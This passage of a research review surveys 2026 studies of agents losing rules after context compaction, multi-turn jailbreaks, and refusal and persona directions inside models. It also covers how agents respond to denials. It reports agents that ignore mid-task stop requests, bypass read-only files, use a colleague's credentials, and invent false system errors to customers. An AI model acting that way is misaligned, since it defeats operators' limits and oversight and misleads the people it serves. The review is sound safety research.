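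The restatements were about 97 percent accurate, but the proposals drifted from the limits. On a four-point scale, adherence was about 0.3 points lower when the user kept asking for improvements than when the user only said "Continue". Both cases had the same number of turns, so the difference comes from what the user asked for.

Kruthof also counts how often a model restated the limits correctly but did not fully respect them in the final proposal. This rate depends heavily on the judge. For GPT-5.4, the most compliant model, it was 7.9 percent when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and 42.1 percent when GPT-5.4 judged itself. Most of the failures Opus found stretched a limit rather than plainly breaking it. Human raters looked at 109 proposals from across the study and found a clear violation in 7.7 percent of those written in a single turn and 36.6 percent of those written under pressure.

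### What compaction removes

Rules can also disappear from the input altogether. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, illustrates this with an office assistant whose stored memory contains a rule against emailing anyone outside the company:

1. A user asks the assistant to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The assistant declines and sends it to someone inside the company instead.
2. The assistant goes on working, and the files and tool results it reads fill up the history.
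3. The surrounding program has a language model replace the older part of the history with a short summary. The summary describes the state of the work but leaves out the rule.
4. The user asks again for the contract to go to the lawyer, and the assistant sends it.

If the summary also leaves out the earlier refusal, the assistant is even less likely to decline. Chen measures the effect of the summary by sending the same request after the full history and after the summary.

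Seven models each went through nine such tasks three times. With the full history, none of them ever broke a rule. After one compaction they did so in 30 percent of runs, from none for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. If they had never received a rule at all, the rate was 47 percent. The increase depended strongly on the kind of rule:

| Rule | Increase after compaction (percentage points) |
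|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | 62 |
| Send status reports only through a set channel | 43 |
| Spend no more than $100 | 43 |
| Deploy only in the approved region | 33 |
| Do not delete production data | 14 |
| Do not read secret access keys | 10 |
| Do not disclose a social security number | 0 |
| Do not switch off audit logging | 0 |

Chen calls the top five soft policies and the other four hard safety norms. The average increase is 50 points for the soft policies and 6 for the hard norms. A model has often learned in training not to disclose a social security number, so it may refuse even when the rule is gone, but it hasn't learned a particular company's spending limit. The smaller increase for hard norms therefore doesn't mean that summaries preserve them better.

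Another language model judged whether each compacted history still contained the rule. In the 90 cases where it did, the agents never broke the rule, and in the 315 where it didn't, they broke it 38 percent of the time. Some of these cases came from tests with an attacker, but the results were almost the same for 81 ordinary compactions, with no violations in the 18 that kept the rule and violations in 40 percent of the other 63. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when a summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports violations in 87 percent of runs when the compacted history omitted the limits and in none when it kept them.

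The evidence supports Chen's conclusion that the model that writes the summary affects how often an agent breaks rules. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 53 percent of runs with a summary by DeepSeek and in 7 percent with its own. But the evidence does not support Chen's other conclusion, that the agent acting on the summary makes no difference. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93 percent for DeepSeek itself.

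The rates also depend on summary length. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, and few real systems would compress hours of work into 15 words. When the limit dropped from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88 to 23 percent, and violations rose from 7 to 28 percent.

But longer summaries lose rules too. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of compaction, mostly on histories of about 100,000 tokens. On average, only 17 percent of users' side instructions survived. Calling an instruction important helped, but even then most were lost. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied recent agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing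 after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

In real sessions between users and coding agents, instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. But earlier and more frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of the two models with the largest input limits. An agent can reread its files to check its progress, but a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. A test that scores only the finished work will therefore not detect the loss of these rules.

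### Keeping the rule outside the summary

Chen's remedy is to store the rules separately and copy them word for word into the history after every compaction. This procedure, called constraint pinning, added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in all seven models. The agents did not become too cautious, completing 99 percent of permitted actions, such as a purchase under the limit, compared with 90 percent when the rule was simply part of the full history. Putting the rule into the system message, which many programs do not compact, worked equally well. But only someone who controls the system message can do this, not a user who states a rule halfway through.

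Pinning needs a rule to quote, so it doesn't cover unstated expectations. It also doesn't settle who may change a rule. A forged message in the operator's name still got agents to break a pinned rule in 17 percent of runs, and Chen sees no complete solution as long as the operator's authority rests on text in the conversation. Chen also notes that each model was tested in only a modest number of runs and that people should check the judges' verdicts on which rules survived.

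Finding the rules is a separate problem, because users mix them with everything else they write. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which the program then attached to the summary. The list captured more than 90 percent of the instructions. Given a choice between following and breaking an instruction, the model followed it in 93 to 96 percent of cases with the list attached, compared with about 54 percent with the summary alone.

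### Telling the causes apart

To find out why an agent broke a rule, a researcher can start with the exact text the model received before the action. If the rule isn't there, putting it back into the same summary shows whether its absence caused the violation. If the rule is there, the researcher can resend the request with the rule repeated beside it. In SCARBench, repeating the rules cut GPT-5.5's unsafe completions from 12.4 to 1.0 percent, so the model had mostly overlooked them. A general reminder is not enough for this test. Qwen3.5 4B skipped the required step in 28 percent of runs when instructed to recover and follow all earlier requirements, barely below the 31 percent without that instruction.

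If the model keeps breaking the rule after the rule is back in its context, something else probably outweighs it. The researcher can then remove the suspected pressure, as Kruthof did by having the user say only "Continue".

Asking the model to recite the rule gives weaker evidence, because the question directs the model to the rule. A correct answer shows that the rule is still available to the model, but the model may have overlooked it when it acted. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may still follow rules it fails to recite. *StateWise* (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write out its current rules before each reply, and the complete list was right only 0.3 percent of the time, although the model followed 79 percent of its rules in ordinary chat.

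Repeating a rule also makes it more recent and more emphatic, which could overcome a weak competing pressure. The test therefore can't clearly distinguish a rule that the agent overlooks from one that something else outweighs. Either could explain the bullet points in Gamage's trials, since the ban stayed in the input and no trial repeated it before the final report.

Several causes can also act together, as in an experiment by Wang and colleagues with an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The rule was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions. But when the user repeated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one reported session,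 the summary had also changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam. If this happened often, the repeated rule conflicted with an instruction in the summary to delete emails.

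## What changes inside the network across turns

The experiments so far infer the effect of the conversation history from what the model writes or does next. With open models, whose parameters anyone can download, researchers can also measure what happens inside the network between the input and the reply. This could help explain why a model complies late in a conversation. For example, an AI shop assistant that eventually forges a receipt may no longer represent the request as harmful, or it may still represent it as harmful and forge the receipt anyway.

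### Activations, directions and patching

A language model splits its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, update these vectors one after another, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines how likely each possible next token is. These vectors, called activations, are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and harmful requests may lie in a different part of that space from harmless ones.

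Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference by running chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged the activations of each group at the same layer and token position and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ − ν

Here μ is the average for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones. Of the many vectors this gives, one for each layer and position, they chose the one with the strongest effect on whether the model refused. Its direction is known as the refusal direction. To find out how far an activation x points that way, researchers compute its projection:

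s = x · r̂

where r̂ has the same direction as r and length 1. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, while (−1, 1) has a projection of only 0.2.

Harmful requests could have a high projection on the direction r even if r played no part in refusal. To test whether it does, Arditi and colleagues added r to the activations of 13 models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, while the models processed harmless requests. The models began to refuse requests they would normally answer. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

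*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but pushing activations along any of them had similar effects, apparently because the different refusals share a common core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work from 2025 that found whole families of directions that can produce refusals. A projection on one direction is therefore an incomplete measure of a model's tendency to refuse.

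Activation patching is another way to test for causes. Researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second. If the second run's output becomes more like the first's, the copied activation contained information that affects the output.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so a direction computed from the two sets could reflect the harm, the refusal or both. Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal in 2025. Husieva and Alvarez (2026) explain in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* that the relevant activations are at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, even if the model complies. At the token marking the end of the user's turn, they cluster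 by whether the model refuses, even if the instruction is harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also added a question that the model should accept if the instruction was harmful and refuse if it was not. This reversed the usual link between harm and refusal, so the model had to judge the harm and could not rely on its tendency to refuse. Together with experiments that changed the model's activations, this test supported the idea that judging harm and refusing are partly separate processes.

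A model can therefore fail by not recognizing that a "replacement document" is a forged receipt, or by recognizing the forgery and writing it anyway. Better recognition of disguised requests would help with the first failure but do little about the second, where a safeguard might instead use the harm signal already present in the network. In the tests by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude seems to have failed in the second way, since it often named the risk in its written reasoning before making a forbidden tool call.

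### The refusal direction, turn by turn

Li and colleagues, who inserted refusals into histories in an experiment described earlier, also followed the refusal direction through multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 8B. A harmful request sent on its own produced a peak in the projection around layer 12. At the last layer, the projections were as follows:

| Input | Projection on the refusal direction |
|---|---|
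| Harmful request on its own | 2.35 |
| Conversation after turn 1 | 0.13 |
| Conversation after turn 2 | 0.08 |
| Conversation after turn 3 | −0.0081 |

The projection falls at every turn, but about 94 percent of the total drop comes between the request on its own and the end of the first turn, when the model has few or no earlier replies to build on. Li and colleagues' map of the activations also has one large jump followed by small steps. Although they describe a steady decline as the model conditions on its own compliant replies, they conclude that an attack doesn't need to weaken refusals gradually.

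The large first drop may simply reflect the different texts in the first two rows, since the attack opens with a milder wording of the request and a role for the model to play. A less openly harmful message should produce a lower projection even if the model's tendency to refuse hasn't changed. Keeping the final request fixed, as in the experiments with edited histories, would avoid this problem.

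Li and colleagues note that harmless conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also have low projections, so a low projection isn't a reliable sign of danger. Attacks can also succeed when the projection is high. With two other attacks, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, the projection stayed clearly positive, yet X-Teaming succeeded on 85.5 percent of the HarmBench requests sent to this model, almost as often as the researchers' own method (89 percent). The projection on this one direction therefore can't fully explain why the model complies.

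### The signal for harm during an attack

Husieva and Alvarez examined whether harm remains visible in the activations as an attack proceeds. They ran Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with up to ten turns per attempt. They found directions for harm using 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic so that the topic would largely cancel out. They tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another data set.

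The measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful conversation has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC rose from early to late turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack, and was highest in the middle and late layers. Giving the model only the latest message instead of the full conversation lowered the AUC, and putting the whole conversation into a single message generally did too.

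Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. If they are right, the models mostly detect the harm but fail to refuse. The result makes this more plausible, but they note that it could also arise because the attacker's later messages are more explicit. The direction that worked best also came from the final turns of attacks, so one would expect it to do well on late turns.

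The direction may also partly reflect the style of an attack. Directions from different attacks had low to moderate similarity, and the one from X-Teaming was nearly at right angles to the others. If all three had represented harm in general, they should have been more alike. A direct test would compare the signal in conversations where the model complied with the signal in those where it refused the same request.

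The evidence on refusal is weaker still. Husieva and Alvarez subtracted the average activation in failed attacks from that in successful ones, rather than comparing refusals with compliant replies. An attack can also fail because the model gives a vague or useless answer without refusing. The resulting direction was only weakly similar to the directions for harm. But both groups of attacks pursue harmful goals, so the subtraction removes much of what they share, including the harm. The two kinds of direction also came from different tokens. The weak similarity therefore fits the idea that harm and refusal are separate, but it would probably have appeared to some extent even if they were not.

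An earlier study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which Husieva and Alvarez describe, seems to show the opposite. As Crescendo conversations with Llama 3 8B went on, the activations for the model's replies moved toward the region where harmless single requests lie. But Husieva and Alvarez measured activations at the end of the user's message, and a model could represent the user's request as harmful and its own answer as ordinary. Bullwinkel and colleagues used only five hand-made attacks on one model, so we don't yet know how common this is.

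### Continuing a text or refusing

If a model represents a request as harmful but still complies, something must outweigh its tendency to refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the tendency to continue a text, which a language model learns before any safety training. The paper studied a single-prompt jailbreak, in which a change in layout made Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B more likely to continue with harmful text.

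The researchers patched one attention head at a time, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another, between a run in which the model refused and one in which it complied. Only a few heads had a large effect. In Llama 2, most of these were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The researchers call a head a continuation head if switching it off makes the attack succeed less often, and a safety head if it supports refusal. When they multiplied the output of three safety heads in Llama 2 by five, the attack's success rate fell on all three sets of harmful requests, from 16 to 4.4 percent, 26 to 16 percent and 58 to 16 percent.

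These results show that particular heads affect whether the model refuses. They are weaker evidence of a competition between continuing and refusing, because the researchers sorted the heads by whether they helped or hindered the attack. Two groups chosen this way will have opposite effects on the attack, whatever function the heads serve. The models also wrote at most 32 tokens per reply, so a reply that began to comply but would have declined later may have counted as a successful attack.

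This idea could explain some effects of conversation history. By the eighth turn, the assistant has mostly been helpful, so the most likely continuation is more help. An earlier refusal would make another refusal more likely, as in the experiments with inserted refusals. But Deng and colleagues tested only single prompts, so nobody has shown that the same heads are responsible in long conversations.

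### Drift from the default persona

A model may also drift from its default persona without an attacker. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the helpful assistant persona that chat models adopt by default. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. They then subtracted the average activation over the roles from the average for the default persona to get a direction, the Assistant Axis. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its default persona.

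Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models drifted only slightly from the default persona when they helped with programming or writing. They drifted further in conversations about emotional problems and in philosophical discussions about AI, so length alone can't explain the drift.

Most of the drift seems to come from the user's latest message. Its content explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the model's position on the axis in its next reply, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. Part of the higher figure probably reflects differences between subjects, because a message about code is easy to tell from one about grief. The history can still matter indirectly, since users write their messages in response to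 it. Similarly, when Wei and colleagues replayed attacks, the later messages often worked without the earlier ones.

Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question in the first turn and a harmful question in the second. The further a model was from the default persona in the first turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the position on the axis accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The particular role matters too. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

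In a stronger test, the researchers set a minimum for the projection on the axis and raised any lower value to that minimum in some of the middle and late layers. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 then gave nearly 60 percent fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, with no loss on four tests of ability. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 had slowly drifted away from the default persona before encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. With this minimum in place and the same user messages, it identified those thoughts as signs of serious distress.

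Later turns can also reverse drift, though the evidence here is a single conversation. Qwen3 took on the role of a dealer in inside information and gave unethical advice. The user then asked a series of practical questions, which brought the model back toward its default persona, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. None of the three models is among the most capable. Qwen3 ran with reasoning switched off, and the other two were not trained to reason at length.

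### Where a safety reminder takes effect

Wang and colleagues, whose paired continuations tested a safety reminder against a neutral one, used patching to find out where in the network the safety reminder acts. They took the activation of the last input token at one layer in the run with the safety reminder and copied it into the run with the neutral reminder. Then they compared the scores for all possible next tokens before and after the patch:

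e = 1 − cos(z, z′)

Here z is the vector of scores without the patch, z′ is the vector with it, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. If the patch changes nothing, e is 0. The measurement was repeated at different layers with 100 pairs of runs for each of the eight agents.

In every agent, the effect was tiny through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply, peaking at a relative depth of 0.958 to 0.984, where 1 is the end of the network. Wang and colleagues call this the late-commit pattern and interpret it as the point where the agent commits to a decision. The median effect at the peak ranged from 0.005 for Mistral Small to 0.167 for Qwen3 14B.

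This kind of patching would probably produce a late peak for almost any two inputs. Both runs end with the same short instruction to choose the next action, so in the early layers the last token's activation contains little information about either reminder, and copying it changes little. Later layers can still draw on the neutral reminder and partly undo a patch made in the middle of the network, but few layers remain to undo one made near the end. A patch after the last layer would reproduce the other run's scores exactly, whatever the two inputs were.

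The depths fit this explanation. The peak is at the last layer in six agents and at the second-to-last layer in the two Gemma agents. With layers numbered from zero, the last of 32 layers has a relative depth of 31/32, or 0.969, and the last of 64 has a relative depth of 63/64, or 0.984. The small differences in relative depth between agents therefore mostly reflect how many layers they have.

Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence against this reading. First, the direction of the change at the peak layer helps distinguish runs that the safety reminder made safe from runs that stayed unsafe, with an AUC of 0.557 to 0.786 on tasks not used to find the direction. But activations next to the output would contain information about the coming action even if the network had determined it much earlier.

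Second, they tested whether the patch changes what an agent does. They selected pairs in which the two reminders led to different first tool calls and counted how often the patched run made exactly the call that had followed the safety reminder. For Qwen3.5 9B, in the 18 pairs that the reminder had rescued, the calls matched in 72 percent with a patch at the peak layer, 33 percent with a patch at half depth, and 22 percent with a random change of the same size at the peak layer. Patching at the peak layer worked better than patching at half depth for most agents and outcomes.

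The random change rules out the possibility that any late disturbance works equally well, but not the effect of proximity, which also predicts that a late patch will do better than one at half depth. The samples are also small, with 5 to 23 pairs each, and the advantage over the random change was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only 5 of 23 comparisons. A more informative control would patch between two neutral reminders with different wording. If the effect peaked at the same depth, the pattern would not be specific to safety.

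Wang and colleagues treat the matter as settled in the main text but are more careful in an appendix. There they report that the effect at the peak layer was clearly smaller with jailbreak text in the history than without it for six of the eight agents. The effect was larger for Gemma 4 12B, and the difference was uncertain for Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak text therefore seems to change how strongly the reminder affects the next token in most agents, though the researchers acknowledge that this comparison does not rule out every explanation based on the layer's late position.

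They also used the size of the effect to predict how whole runs would end. For each agent, they fitted a simple statistical model on all tasks but one and tested it on the remaining task. For persistent unsafe runs, the predictor was the difference between the effect with the jailbreak text and the effect without it.

| Outcome | Highest AUC | Lowest AUC | Agents clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
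| Rescue | 0.675 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.463 | 2 of 8 |
| Collateral loss | 0.777 (Qwen3.5 9B) | 0.474 | 4 of 7 |
| Persistent unsafe | 0.702 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.346 | 3 of 8 |

The last column counts the agents whose 95 percent confidence interval lies entirely above 0.5. The highest values are the best of seven or eight agents, so chance has probably raised them somewhat, and some of the lowest are based on very few cases. Even the best result would make a poor alarm. Only 60 of the 768 benign runs of Qwen3.5 9B ended in collateral loss. Averaged over different alarm thresholds, about 21 percent of the runs the predictor flagged would be actual cases of collateral loss, compared with about 8 percent if runs were flagged at random.

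## Experiments on agents that meet a refusal or a block

In most of the experiments so far, the model may refuse a request. An agent can also have its own request refused, as when the payment tool rejects the refund agent's $180 payment. The agent's next step determines whether the limit holds and whether the customer gets a true account of what happened.

### Possible responses to a block

| Response | Example | Legitimate? |
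|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Tells the customer it can't refund more than $100 | Yes |
| Ask for authority | Asks a supervisor to approve $180 and waits for the answer | Yes |
| Repeat the failed call | Sends the $180 payment again | Only after a temporary fault or a new approval |
| Take another permitted route | Passes the case to the returns department, which may refund the full price | Yes |
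| Take a forbidden route | Pays $90 twice | No |
| Make a false claim | Says the refund has gone through, or that the bank's server is down | No |

The two kinds of detour are hardest to tell apart here. The payment system accepts each $90 payment, but a call can succeed without being allowed, so the agent has to consider what the limit is for.

*AC4A* (2026), a system that controls what agents may access, treats denials as a normal part of an agent's work. The operator's instructions, given in advance, determine how the agent responds. It may, for example, ask the user for permission, skip the action or retry it.

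### A notice that denies access

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents working credentials for a server and the harmless task of reporting how full its disk was. When an agent connected, it received a notice, called the Recuse Signal, that automated access was prohibited and that AI agents should disconnect and tell their operator. Nothing enforced the notice, which works like robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away from certain pages.

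GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each had five trials per condition, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had two. All three withdrew every time they received the notice. Without it, both GPT models completed the task every time, so the notice caused them to withdraw. When Munirathinam added a claim to the prompt that the server's owner had authorized the check, GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still withdrew every time.

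A larger experiment, with 20 trials per model, shows that agents don't always comply with the notice:

| Model | Withdrew after the notice |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 |

The experiment also included Llama 3.3 70B, which mostly produced unusable output. It registered the notice in only three trials and went ahead in all three. An attempted command counted as going ahead even if the test's safeguards stopped it.

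The models seem to have responded to the content of the notice, because none withdrew in 176 trials with milder notices that contained only a warning or a request to slow down. But no agent passed the warning on to its operator in 100 trials, so an operator who relies on agents to report such warnings may never hear of them.

Claude Code explained that it withdrew despite the claimed permission because it considered the server's own notice more authoritative than a statement in the prompt about what the owner wanted. This reasoning makes an agent harder to deceive with a false claim of permission. But if the owner really had authorized the check, GPT-4o was arguably right to go ahead. The notice is also only text, and a malicious server could use one to turn legitimate agents away. Reporting the conflict to the operator, as Claude Code did, is sensible whether or not the permission was real.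 Claude Code lost little by doing so here, though, because it had already run the command and received the disk figures along with the notice before it declined to continue.

### A request to stop partway through a task

Munirathinam also tested whether agents stop when asked to partway through a task. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried out a short, read-only health check of a server. After the first or second command, they received a request to run no more commands and report what they had done. Neither model stopped in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check.

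In half of these trials, the request appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents always acknowledged it, but only after they had finished the work. Failure to notice the request therefore can't explain all the results.

In a repeat of the version that put the request in the command output, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. On a simulated task, Gemini stopped in all 20 trials, while five other models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in at most five of 20. Gemini had been the least compliant of the four models in the table above, so an agent's response to a notice at login is a poor predictor of whether it will stop later.

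The agents had only a few harmless commands left, and Munirathinam notes that they may have been finishing the task rather than ignoring the request to stop. A longer task, or one in which each further step did damage, would help distinguish these explanations. Developers also train some models to distrust instructions in tool results because attackers can plant them there, and a genuine request to stop looks much like a planted one.

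### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent may also repeat a failed call with no reason to expect a different result. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this tendency in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The failures were ordinary mistakes, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date, so repeating the call wasted a step but broke no rule.

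Gumaan compared the probability of the same call before and after the failure:

G = log P(a given C) − log P(a given C, a and e)

Here, a is the failed call, e is the error message, and C is the history before the call. If the agent learns from the error, the call becomes less likely and G is positive. G was negative for all six models. On average, the failure made each token of the call about 2.8 times as likely as before. Among four candidate calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

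After a failed call, the history contains both the text of the call and the error message. To separate their effects on whether the model repeats the call, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message that only acknowledged the call. The text of the call alone accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The error message made a repeat slightly more likely in simulated office tasks and slightly less likely in program repair. The models therefore seem to copy the call because it appears in the history, much as the guards in the refund queue repeated an earlier decision.

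The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. If each model always chose its most likely next token, the three SmolLM2 models would repeat the failed office call exactly in 27 to 43 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 percent for the other three models.

One of those three, Qwen2.5 0.5B, also worked freely on 24 tasks with up to six steps each. Gumaan changed how the surrounding program handled failures:

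| After a failed call, the program | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31 | 42 |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 58 |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16 | 33 |
| Keeps the call but makes exact repeats impossible | 8 | 42 |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80 | 33 |

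Deleting the failure worked worst because the model then received the same input as before and, with no random variation in its output, made the same call again. Blocking exact repeats nearly eliminated them but solved no more tasks. Instructing the model not to repeat calls helped it solve four more tasks, although the effect on repetition could be due to chance.

The tendency to copy was weaker in the larger model of each family, so the results may not apply well to the models that companies use as agents. A line fitted to the six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan therefore warns against using it as a prediction.

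### How agents respond to denials

A denied tool call, unlike one that causes an ordinary error, may be well formed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that checks an agent's tool calls against formal rules and blocks those that break them. When the guardrail gave no reason, Qwen3.5 2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. When the guardrail explained what was missing, the model made 1.4. Across all the models tested, explanations raised the share of denied actions that agents later completed legitimately, for instance after getting the user's confirmation, from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. That share is still small, but some of the missing requirements may have been impossible to meet.

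Larger agents also keep trying, though they don't always repeat the same call. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks with and without security restrictions. The strictest setting limited network access, made system folders read-only and withheld administrator rights. The agents received no explanation, only an ordinary system error when they hit a limit.

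A third of the trials in this setting met at least one block. Trials with a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, while trials with denied attempts to use administrator rights averaged 1.4 of those denials. Repeated network denials can come from different requests. In one task that needed a statistics package, agents usually found the main download server blocked and tried others until they reached a permitted one that had the package. The policy allowed this, but the agents discovered that by trial and error and could not tell from the errors alone whether the operator would have minded.

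In *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask before acting, no model took a denied action in 268 cases. If the cases are representative, the true rate is probably below 1.4 percent. The benchmark's figure doesn't count looking for another way to do the task, which is mostly what the persistent coding agents did, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. An agent also has less reason to keep trying after a clear refusal of permission than after a network error.

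Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, show how much an explicit rule can matter. They continued 100 real coding sessions, with a language model writing the user's messages and the tool results. In one scenario, the server rejected the agent's credentials, and a nearby file contained a colleague's valid ones. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions.

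In another scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only. GPT-5.6 Terra bypassed the protection most often. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek stopped entirely, but Kimi continued. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek had probably treated the read-only error as a technical obstacle, and a developer who had forgotten to unlock the file might even have wanted them to bypass it. Uncertainty about what the error meant can't fully explain Kimi's behavior.

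The wording of a refusal also affects what agents do. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents whose search tool refused to return results. On average across Claude Haiku and Qwen3 8B, agents declined to answer the question in 79.5 percent of cases after a bare refusal, 83.7 percent after an explanation and 92.5 percent after a direct instruction. A bare refusal worked no better than an empty list of results. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a design guide for the programs that run agents, recommends that a refusal name who or what refused, state that the action did not happen and, for firm rules, forbid workarounds.

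### False excuses when the rules conflict

Suppose the shop tells its refund agent always to help, never to mention its limits and never to send a customer elsewhere. If a customer asks for a $180 refund, any honest reply breaks one of these rules. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) studies such conflicts in bank agents running on GPT-4o. It uses the term "constraint-evasive fabrication" for cases where an agent invents an outside obstacle instead of admitting that its rules prevent it from helping.

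The study began with an incident during a deployment test. A user threatened that the agent's connection would die, and the agent answered with what looked like a Python error. It did so three times, then returned to normal when the user offered a one-time password. Rodríguez and colleagues say no such error had occurred. The memory addresses in the messages support this, because they contain the letter w, which real addresses never do. A real fault would otherwise be worth considering, since the messages closely resemble those of a common Python library for retrying failed calls. The simulated crashes did not recur in the controlled experiments.

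In those experiments, a control program blocked what the customer wanted, and a second language model played the increasingly frustrated customer. Successive versions of the instructions left the agent fewer honest replies. In 360 turns under the first four versions, the agent invented no obstacles, but it revealed data from its instructions 62 times and dropped its role as a bank employee 26 times. After the researchers removed the data and began checking whether the agent stayed in its role, it started making things up. For example, it told a customer that a transfer of records to the billing module was taking longer than expected, although its instructions mentioned no such module.

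The main test had eight sessions of 60 turns each. Invented obstacles appeared in six sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32, and took up between 1 and 30 turns in each of those six. The four sessions with the strictest rules had 71 such turns in total, and the four with milder rules had 14.

Rodríguez and colleagues overstate how spontaneous the fabrication was. One early version of the rules permitted plausible explanations, another hinted at fabrication, and the strictest version came with examples. The versions seem to build on one another, so the later ones probably included the permission and the hints. The permission and hints weren't enough by themselves, since the agent didn't fabricate when it first received them. Even under the strictest rules, one of the four sessions contained no fabrication. Under the milder rules, an agent for the bank's compliance department avoided fabricating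 by saying that it was not authorized to comment. An operator can probably prevent many of these fabrications by giving the agent an honest way to decline.

To test whether the agent would stop fabricating once it had the customer's correct balance, the researchers inserted the balance into its context partway through each run. When they inserted it at turn 5, before any fabrication, the agent used it. When they inserted it at turn 10, after one fabricated reply, the agent acknowledged the balance but still blamed the system. In the other four runs, they inserted it after two to six fabricated replies, and the agent ignored it and kept fabricating for 5 to 14 more turns.

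This fits the idea that each invented excuse makes the next more likely. But the researchers acknowledge that they ran each condition only once, and the later insertions also came after longer conversations. The strictest rules also barred the agent from retracting what it had said, which may be why it ignored the balance. Replacing the fabricated replies with honest ones in the same history would separate these explanations. The study tested only one model, from 2024, in one setting, a retail bank, though it covered five departments.

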